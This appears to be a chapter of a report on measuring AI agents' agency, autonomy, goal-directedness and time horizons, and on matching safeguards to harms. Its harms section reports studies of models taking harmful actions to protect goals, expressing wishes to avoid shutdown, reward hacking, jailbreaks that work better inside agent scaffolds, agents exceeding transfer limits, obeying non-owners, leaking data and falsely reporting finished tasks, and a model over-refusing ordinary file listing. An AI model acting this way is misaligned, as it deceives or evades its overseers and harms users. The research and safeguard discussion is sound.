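An assessor can determine a system's level on Safin and Balta's agency scale largely from a list of its tools and permissions, but autonomy also depends on what happens when the system runs. Lassiter and Bent say, without giving a count, that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A benchmark score is a poor guide to autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it, because an agent that can finish every task alone may be part of a product that asks for approval at each step.

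Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" instead. The tester chooses a success rate and first runs the agent without a user. If the agent reaches that rate, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, the tester adds a user who can approve or reject actions, as at level 4, and then one who gives feedback, as at level 3. This continues until the agent reaches the rate, and the help it needed determines its level.

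This procedure still depends on capability. Shavit and colleagues imagine an assistant that buys a plane ticket instead of cheesecake ingredients. It would fail when running alone and might succeed if a user could reject the ticket, so the procedure would place it at level 4. But in ordinary use it buys the ticket without asking anyone, which is level 5 behaviour. The procedure finds the least help an agent needs to work well, and a careless developer may provide less than that.

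Records of actual use avoid this problem. Lassiter and Bent list one such measure, the human intervention rate, which is how often a supervisor has to approve, reverse or correct what an agent does. But a low rate could mean either that the agent rarely makes mistakes or that nobody is checking.

None of these measures covers what a system does when nobody has given it a task. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) rates each system once while it is working for a user and once while it is idle. To score 4 out of 5 for idle behaviour, a system must keep acting on its own after the tester removes all prompts, schedules and outside events. A program that posts a quotation every hour fails because a timer triggers everything it does. Of six products, only Airi, a companion chatbot, passed. The test is more useful than this result, because Presgraves was the only rater, also developed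 Airi, and rated the other five products mainly from public documentation.

### Measuring goal-directedness

If a system does badly at a task, it may lack the ability or it may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

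GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*_c − *R*₀)

*R* is the model's average result on a task, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*_c is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, the model had to choose two blocks from a set of three, four or five and build the tallest possible tower. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. The model could measure each one any number of times, but the measurements were noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. To estimate *R*_c, the experimenters recorded the model's errors in a separate task where it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

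In an invented example, two blocks chosen at random have an average total height of 15 centimetres. Given its measuring skill, a model should build towers averaging 17 centimetres. If its towers average 16, it scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring skill allows.

In other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes despite random errors and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks. Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the margin of error was too large to rule out full use. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring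 was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once before it started building, although it wrote that it should probably measure again.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers only a little, and they still fell well short of what its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. The score also differs from skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement when that was the whole task, but were no better than the other models when they also had to plan the arrangement.

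The experiment used only toy blocks, and it left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies. It also measured only how hard a model pursued the goal in its prompt. A model trained to finish quickly may have stopped measuring because it was pursuing that goal instead, so a low score does not show that a model has weak goals in general.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that repeated failure may reflect a lack of ability. It therefore combines tests of behaviour with probes, which are simple tools for checking whether a model's internal activity contains information about its goal. The agent coped with changes to the task that did not make it harder, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected the agent.

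### METR's measure of task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known figures on how well AI agents handle long tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs each AI agent six times on each task, and fits a curve of this form:

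P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time, and *a* and *b* are numbers that METR fits for each agent. The probability is one half when *a* = *b* log *t*, so the time horizon is e^(*a*/*b*).

GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

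METR (2026) estimated in January 2026 that the horizon was doubling about every 131 days for models released since 2023. By May, the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave an update in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

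The time horizon is only an indirect measure of long-term planning, because it records only whether the agent succeeded. Long tasks often require planning, and METR excludes work that people could easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. But an agent that writes a whole program in one go, because it has learned how such programs look, gets the same credit as one that works out a plan and revises it. An agent that plans well still fails if it doesn't know the programming language a task requires, and a chess program that looks many moves ahead would have no time horizon on METR's tasks.

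METR (2026) has tried to correct the misreading that the time horizon shows how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The measure fits best under goal complexity, for which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using task length, compared with human effort, as a proxy.

An assessor should also be careful with any one model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

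The same proportional increase in task length doesn't always bring the same increase in difficulty either. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

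### Why a single total misleads

Once each dimension has a number, a natural next step is to add the numbers up. The example below uses invented systems and scores, with each of Chan and colleagues' four characteristics scored from 0 to 4.

| | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Directness of impact | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Goal-directedness | 3 | 3 | 3 |
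| Long-term planning | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 11 | 15 |
| Total with directness counted twice | 13 | 15 | 19 |

X might be a research agent that plans well but only writes reports, and Y might be a simpler program that makes payments. X leads 12 to 11 if all four characteristics count equally, but Y leads 15 to 13 if directness counts double. Y leads whenever directness has more than 4/3 the weight of each other characteristic, and nothing about the systems determines whether it should.

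Z's scores are at least as high as those of X and Y on every characteristic and higher on at least one, so Z ranks above both under any positive weights. Only rankings of this kind hold regardless of the weights chosen.

Equal weights would not solve the problem, because the levels only give an order. Nobody has shown that the step from level 1 to 2 is as big as the step from 3 to 4, and Fithian's result shows how uneven the steps can be even on a scale of minutes and hours. If level 2 were worth 2.75 points, Y's total would rise to 12.5 and exceed X's with the weights unchanged.

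Presgraves averages scores on seven dimensions, which can hide where a difference between systems comes from. While working for a user, Airi averages 3.71 and Claude Code, an agent that writes software, averages 2.29. The two score the same on acting on their environment and on forming goals, so Airi's whole lead comes from the other five dimensions, which include social behaviour, creativity and memory across sessions. Someone worried about an agent deleting files would learn more from the separate scores, which Presgraves also regards as the meaningful result.

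The efficacy scale has the same weakness to a lesser extent. Except in the observation row, each level in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table is the sum of 1, 2 or 3 points for impact and 0, 1 or 2 points for the environment. Reporting the two parts separately would be better.

### Rating the deployed system

A rating describes a model together with its tools, permissions and setting. On Safin and Balta's agency scale, the same model could be at level 1 in a plain chat window, level 3 with web search, level 4 if it can save drafts and level 5 if it can pay invoices. Its autonomy could vary just as much, depending on when it has to ask for approval. METR tests a model in combination with software that gives it tools and manages its work, so the resulting time horizon depends on both the model and the software.

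An old rating can therefore mislead even if the model has not changed. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment.

Permissions may also fail to hold. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* distinguishes between what an agent's design makes possible, what it has permission to do, and what it actually does. For example, an agent that can run code and rewrite its own configuration may have permission only for routine work and do only that. The paper argues that nobody can guarantee that permissions and monitoring will keep such an agent below the level its design allows. An assessor should therefore record two profiles for it, one for the system as its owner has set it up and one for what it could do if those limits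 failed.

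## Using the rating to foresee harm and choose safeguards

Chan and colleagues want people to anticipate the harms of agentic systems before those systems are widely used. Their argument suggests which harms to worry about when a system rates high on one of their four characteristics, though they do not match each characteristic to a single harm.

### How more agency could lead to harm

Long-term planning raises the risk of delayed and systemic harms, which take time to appear and affect a whole society. A recommender that maximises viewing over several months can do so by finding videos that people already like, but also by changing what they like. Changing their tastes is much less useful for maximising only the next click. No single recommendation does much damage, so someone who checked them one at a time would probably find nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues concede that the evidence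 on whether social media harms mental health or polarises politics is mixed, but they still think platforms with billions of users warrant caution.

A system that needs few instructions (underspecification) and little help (directness of impact) is easier to put in charge of something important. A government might deliberately hand over tax policy. Separate organisations might also each hand over one function without seeing a risk large enough to worry about. Taking back control would be hard because people would have to understand the plan behind a long series of decisions. Chan and colleagues cite Seth Lazar's view that a community governs itself only if it knows the reasons for decisions as well as what was decided.

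Goal-directedness can lead to reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. One program that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners scored highly by leaving the track and circling endlessly instead of finishing the race. Chan and colleagues discuss reward hacking among the harms that nobody has identified yet, because designers can't list in advance every shortcut a system might find.

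They also fear that power will become more concentrated, since large companies have most of the computing power needed to build highly agentic systems and could use those systems to take over tasks such as running businesses. This worry is reasonable, but a rating of agency does little to help assess it, because the rating doesn't depend on who owns the system.

### What experiments have found

In 2023, the evidence that language models might seek power came mostly from text the models wrote. Perez and colleagues had found in 2022 that models trained with more reinforcement learning more often expressed goals such as gaining wealth or persuading their operator not to shut them off. Chan and colleagues warned that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

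*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) tests what models do in 94 scenarios, each of which gives a model a goal, a simulated mailbox and eight tools. The messages reveal a threat to the goal and contain the details the model would need to take a harmful action against that threat. The model can also decline the task. In some runs, a note says that the harmful action is the only way to save the goal, and in others the model has to work this out for itself. The model sometimes attempted the harmful action early on and then refused to continue. Attempting the action goes beyond expressing a goal, but the tools were the same in these runs, so the results don't show whether a less agentic system would have done less harm.

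Other studies come closer to answering that question by testing the same model with and without an agent program. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested models with harmful requests, both on their own and inside five agent programs for scientific work. When an automated method reworded the requests to overcome refusals, GPT-5.5 complied with 2% of them on its own and 38–60% inside an agent program. For GPT-5.6-Luna, compliance rose from 10% to 28–66%. With some other combinations of model and program, compliance stayed the same or fell.

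*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models able to process images were worse at refusing dangerous requests when they used tools such as zooming. Zooming in on a picture doesn't change the outside world, so greater directness of impact can't explain this result.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older models the same banking requests with and without a tool for transferring money. The rules included a $1,000 limit per transfer. With the tool, Llama 3.1 broke the rules or tried to in 63% of ordinary cases, and in 85% of cases where the request made the transfer sound like an internal adjustment. The figures for Mistral 7B were 0% and 76%. Without the tool, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, and Mistral did so in at most 18% of cases of any kind. The comparison exaggerates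 the tool's effect, because a model that can only write text cannot make a forbidden transfer. This difference is also why directness of impact matters, since bad advice does no damage until a person acts on it.

More agency does not always make a model more harmful. In *The A-R Behavioral Space*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave four models 30 openly malicious instructions. The models either acted at once, planned first, or planned and reflected on security first. The table shows the percentage of instructions on which each model used a tool.

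| Model | Acts at once | Plans first | Plans and reflects first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 43 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Mistral | 50 | 50 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 20 | 30 | 7 |

Reflection helped DeepSeek-chat a great deal and Mistral hardly at all, and it made Llama too cautious. Llama acted on all ten legitimate requests when it responded at once but on only four after reflecting, and it refused one request to list the files in a folder. Yu and colleagues call the three set-ups levels of autonomy, but supervision was the same in all of them. The results are better evidence about planning than about autonomy, though the instruction to think about security may have caused most of the effect.

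Underspecification can also change how people behave. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which people asked machines for more dishonesty when they could set a general goal than when they had to specify each action. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) attributes this to ambiguity, which people can use to justify themselves. For example, telling a program to maximise profit may feel less like cheating than telling it to lie.

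None of these experiments varied only how closely a person supervised the system, so the claim that less supervision leads to more harm still rests on arguments and case studies. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and control of files. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and in several cases reported finishing tasks they had not finished. The paper's eleven case studies show that such failures happen in realistic conditions, but not how many closer supervision would have prevented.

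### Three parties and seven practices

Shavit and colleagues divide the work of preventing harm among three parties. The model developer trains the model. The system deployer builds and runs the product around it, which includes choosing its tools and interface. The user starts the system and gives it goals. These roles can overlap. In their example of a scheduling assistant that uses GPT-4, OpenAI is the developer, OpenAI and the app's maker are both deployers, and the customer is the user.

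Shavit and colleagues imagine an assistant that buys a plane ticket to Japan instead of cheesecake ingredients. The developer could have prevented this by making the model more reliable, the deployer by requiring approval for purchases, and the user by refusing to let it spend money. Since each can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated. Who that is may depend on the setting. More responsibility may fall on the doctor if a hospital uses a diagnostic agent, and on the company if it sells the same agent as a consumer app.

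Shavit and colleagues propose seven practices. The last column matches each practice to the dimension it mainly addresses, a link they do not make themselves.

| Practice | What it involves | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating suitability for the task | The deployer or user tests the system in conditions close to real use | Environmental complexity |
| Constraining actions and requiring approval | A person authorises important actions, and some actions are off limits | Directness of impact |
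| Setting default behaviours | The developer builds in sensible assumptions, such as that users would rather not spend money | Underspecification |
| Making activity legible | The deployer shows the user what the agent did and its stated reasoning | Long-term planning |
| Automatic monitoring | A second AI system checks the agent's reasoning and actions | Independent execution |
| Attributability | An identifier connects the agent to an accountable person | Directness of impact |
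| Interruptibility | The user can stop the agent at any time | Independent execution |

A system's profile can help an assessor decide which practices matter most. A research agent that only writes reports hardly needs approval for its actions, but its user needs a record of where it searched. A simple program that pays invoices may need approval for large payments even though it does no planning.

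Every safeguard has drawbacks. A user who has to approve dozens of actions will start to approve them without thinking, so it makes sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse and review the rest afterwards. Using the agent's own model to monitor it can double the running cost, while a smaller model is cheaper but may miss problems. Stopping an agent can also leave a job half done. Shavit and colleagues suggest preparing a message in advance so that, if an agent is stopped after inviting two of five people to a meeting, those two are told it may not happen. They also warn that fixed restrictions may become less effective as agenticness rises.

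### How small errors add up

Long tasks are risky because rare mistakes accumulate. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that a single failure ruins the task. A task with *n* steps then succeeds with probability

P(success) = *p*ⁿ

A system that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 100-step task without error about 37% of the time. At 99.9% reliability per step, it completes 100 steps without error about 90% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about 37% of the time. To be equally reliable on a task ten times as long, the system needs an error rate per step about ten times lower.

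Real agents don't fit this formula exactly, partly because they can correct mistakes. If an agent that is 99% reliable at each step notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. Failures are also not fully independent, as GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many of METR's tasks suggest. An early mistake can make later ones more likely.

Testing each kind of step separately is not enough. One company that built a troubleshooting agent on GPT-4 wrote separate tests for gathering information, calculating and reasoning. Shavit and colleagues recommend this approach but point out that an agent may do well on each step and still fail to chain the steps together.

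The formula also helps to show which steps are worth having a person approve. If only five of the 100 steps are impossible to undo, the chance of a mistake in at least one of those five is about 5%, compared with 63% for the whole task. A person can check five steps carefully, but this works only if they can see whether an earlier mistake, such as a wrong account number, has affected the step they are approving.

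### Whether to draw a line

Chan and colleagues suggest that society might set a threshold of agency and bar any system above it from sectors such as energy, finance, health care, criminal justice and the military. A threshold for overall agency would have the same problem as any single score, which is how to weight the different dimensions, so limits on separate dimensions would work better. For example, a health regulator could let a system plan a patient's treatment but require a doctor's approval before it orders drugs.

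Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that nobody should build an agent that can write and run new code beyond the constraints people have set. Such an agent is the highest of their five levels, which are ranked by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the levels in between, the model chooses between paths, then how to use tools, then which steps to take and when to stop. Below the highest level, developers can limit the damage by controlling which code the agent can use. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in which computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people found the error by checking other warning systems.

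Their case rests on a review of research, products and news reports for benefits and risks to 14 values. They conclude that risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy, although efficiency and some other benefits can grow too. They reached this conclusion by reasoning from the review, and did not measure how often harm occurs at each level.

The line is also hard to apply. Many programmers now use agents that write and run code. If such an agent can't leave an isolated test environment, it arguably stays within its constraints, so the constraints matter more than the code. An agent one level lower could empty a bank account with a payment tool that its developer supplied.

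The alternative is to increase duties gradually. *Lost in Definition* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that defence agencies rigorously test high-autonomy agents that affect critical systems and test low-autonomy advisory tools less. A rule still has to specify where heavier testing begins, but a misplaced threshold does less damage if a system just below it has most of the same duties.

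### Whether the terms are too vague for rules

Either kind of rule needs clear terms, and "agent" is unclear. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, compares two papers from the same AI conference. One used the word for linked language models that make medical decisions, and the other for programs that learn to play hide and seek. Bad definitions could then end up in policy. CSIS warns that a government buyer who asks for "agentic capabilities" might get little more than a chatbot, or a system with more autonomy than the buyer realises.

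Bent counts a system as an agent only if it measurably changes its environment, pursues goals through several steps and keeps track of the state of its surroundings. A system that meets these conditions then gets a level on each of five dimensions. A robot vacuum cleaner, for instance, has intermediate autonomy because it can work alone and return to its charger, but it hardly learns from experience.

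These levels would help a buyer more than the word "agent" does, but the threshold would be a risky way to decide which systems a law covers. Bent thinks many recommenders fall below it. Chan and colleagues single out the delayed harms of recommenders that plan for long-term viewing. Such a system might meet the threshold, but its owner would have a strong incentive to argue that it did not. A law could avoid this problem by basing duties on the individual dimensions, whether or not the system counts as an agent.

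Public bodies have begun to describe agency as a matter of degree. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, found only one governance framework specifically for agentic AI, which Singapore released in January 2026. The framework says agents usually have "some degree of independent planning and action taking" and notes that there is no consensus on a definition. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* (2026) describes AI agents as acting with "a degree of autonomy". It suggests that policymakers could classify systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact, but doesn't set levels or attach duties to them.

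### Whether talk of agency excuses people

Chan and colleagues argue that agency and responsibility are separate, so a system can have a lot of agency while people remain responsible for what it does. They are replying to some critics' objection that calling software an agent distracts from the people who built it. They add that if we assume AI systems can't have agency, we may not notice when we are giving up our own.

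Popa also argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) that responsibility stays with people, because an AI system's goals ultimately come from them. Popa imagines a mental health app that overestimates the risk of self-harm whenever its assessment is uncertain. The app makes each judgement, but its designers chose the goal of encouraging people to seek help. If the app fails, responsibility may lie with the designers and perhaps also with the clinicians who thought it suitable for the patient.

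These are arguments about who should be responsible, and people may not see it that way in practice. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested this in five online experiments with people from Britain and the United States. Participants read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, and then rated the AI and its user from 0 to 100. One experiment, with about 160 people, varied the AI's agency. Each group read one version of the story and gave these average ratings:

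| Version of the story | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: the user orders the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Medium: the user asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| High: the AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The user's blame falls from 87 to 50 once the AI chooses the means, but the user's own conduct changes too. Ordering a crime is worse than asking for money, so people were probably right to blame the second user less, and the drop supports the critics less than it first seems to. Raising the AI's agency from medium to high did not significantly change how far people saw the AI as the cause.

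Another experiment provides better evidence for the critics. Carro and Lagnado described the AI in the medium version as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and an agentic tool that carried it out. The user still only asked for money, but the user's rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, and the user's blame rating fell from 50 to 28. Describing a system differently can therefore affect how responsible people hold its user.

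In a further experiment, the developer had either released the AI despite knowing that it could attack banks or failed to test for this. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both cases. Mentioning the developer lowered participants' ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. These are opinions about invented stories, and a court might decide differently. Still, they suggest that people's judgments depend on who they are told was involved, so an assessment should name whoever set the system's goals, chose its tools and decided to release it.
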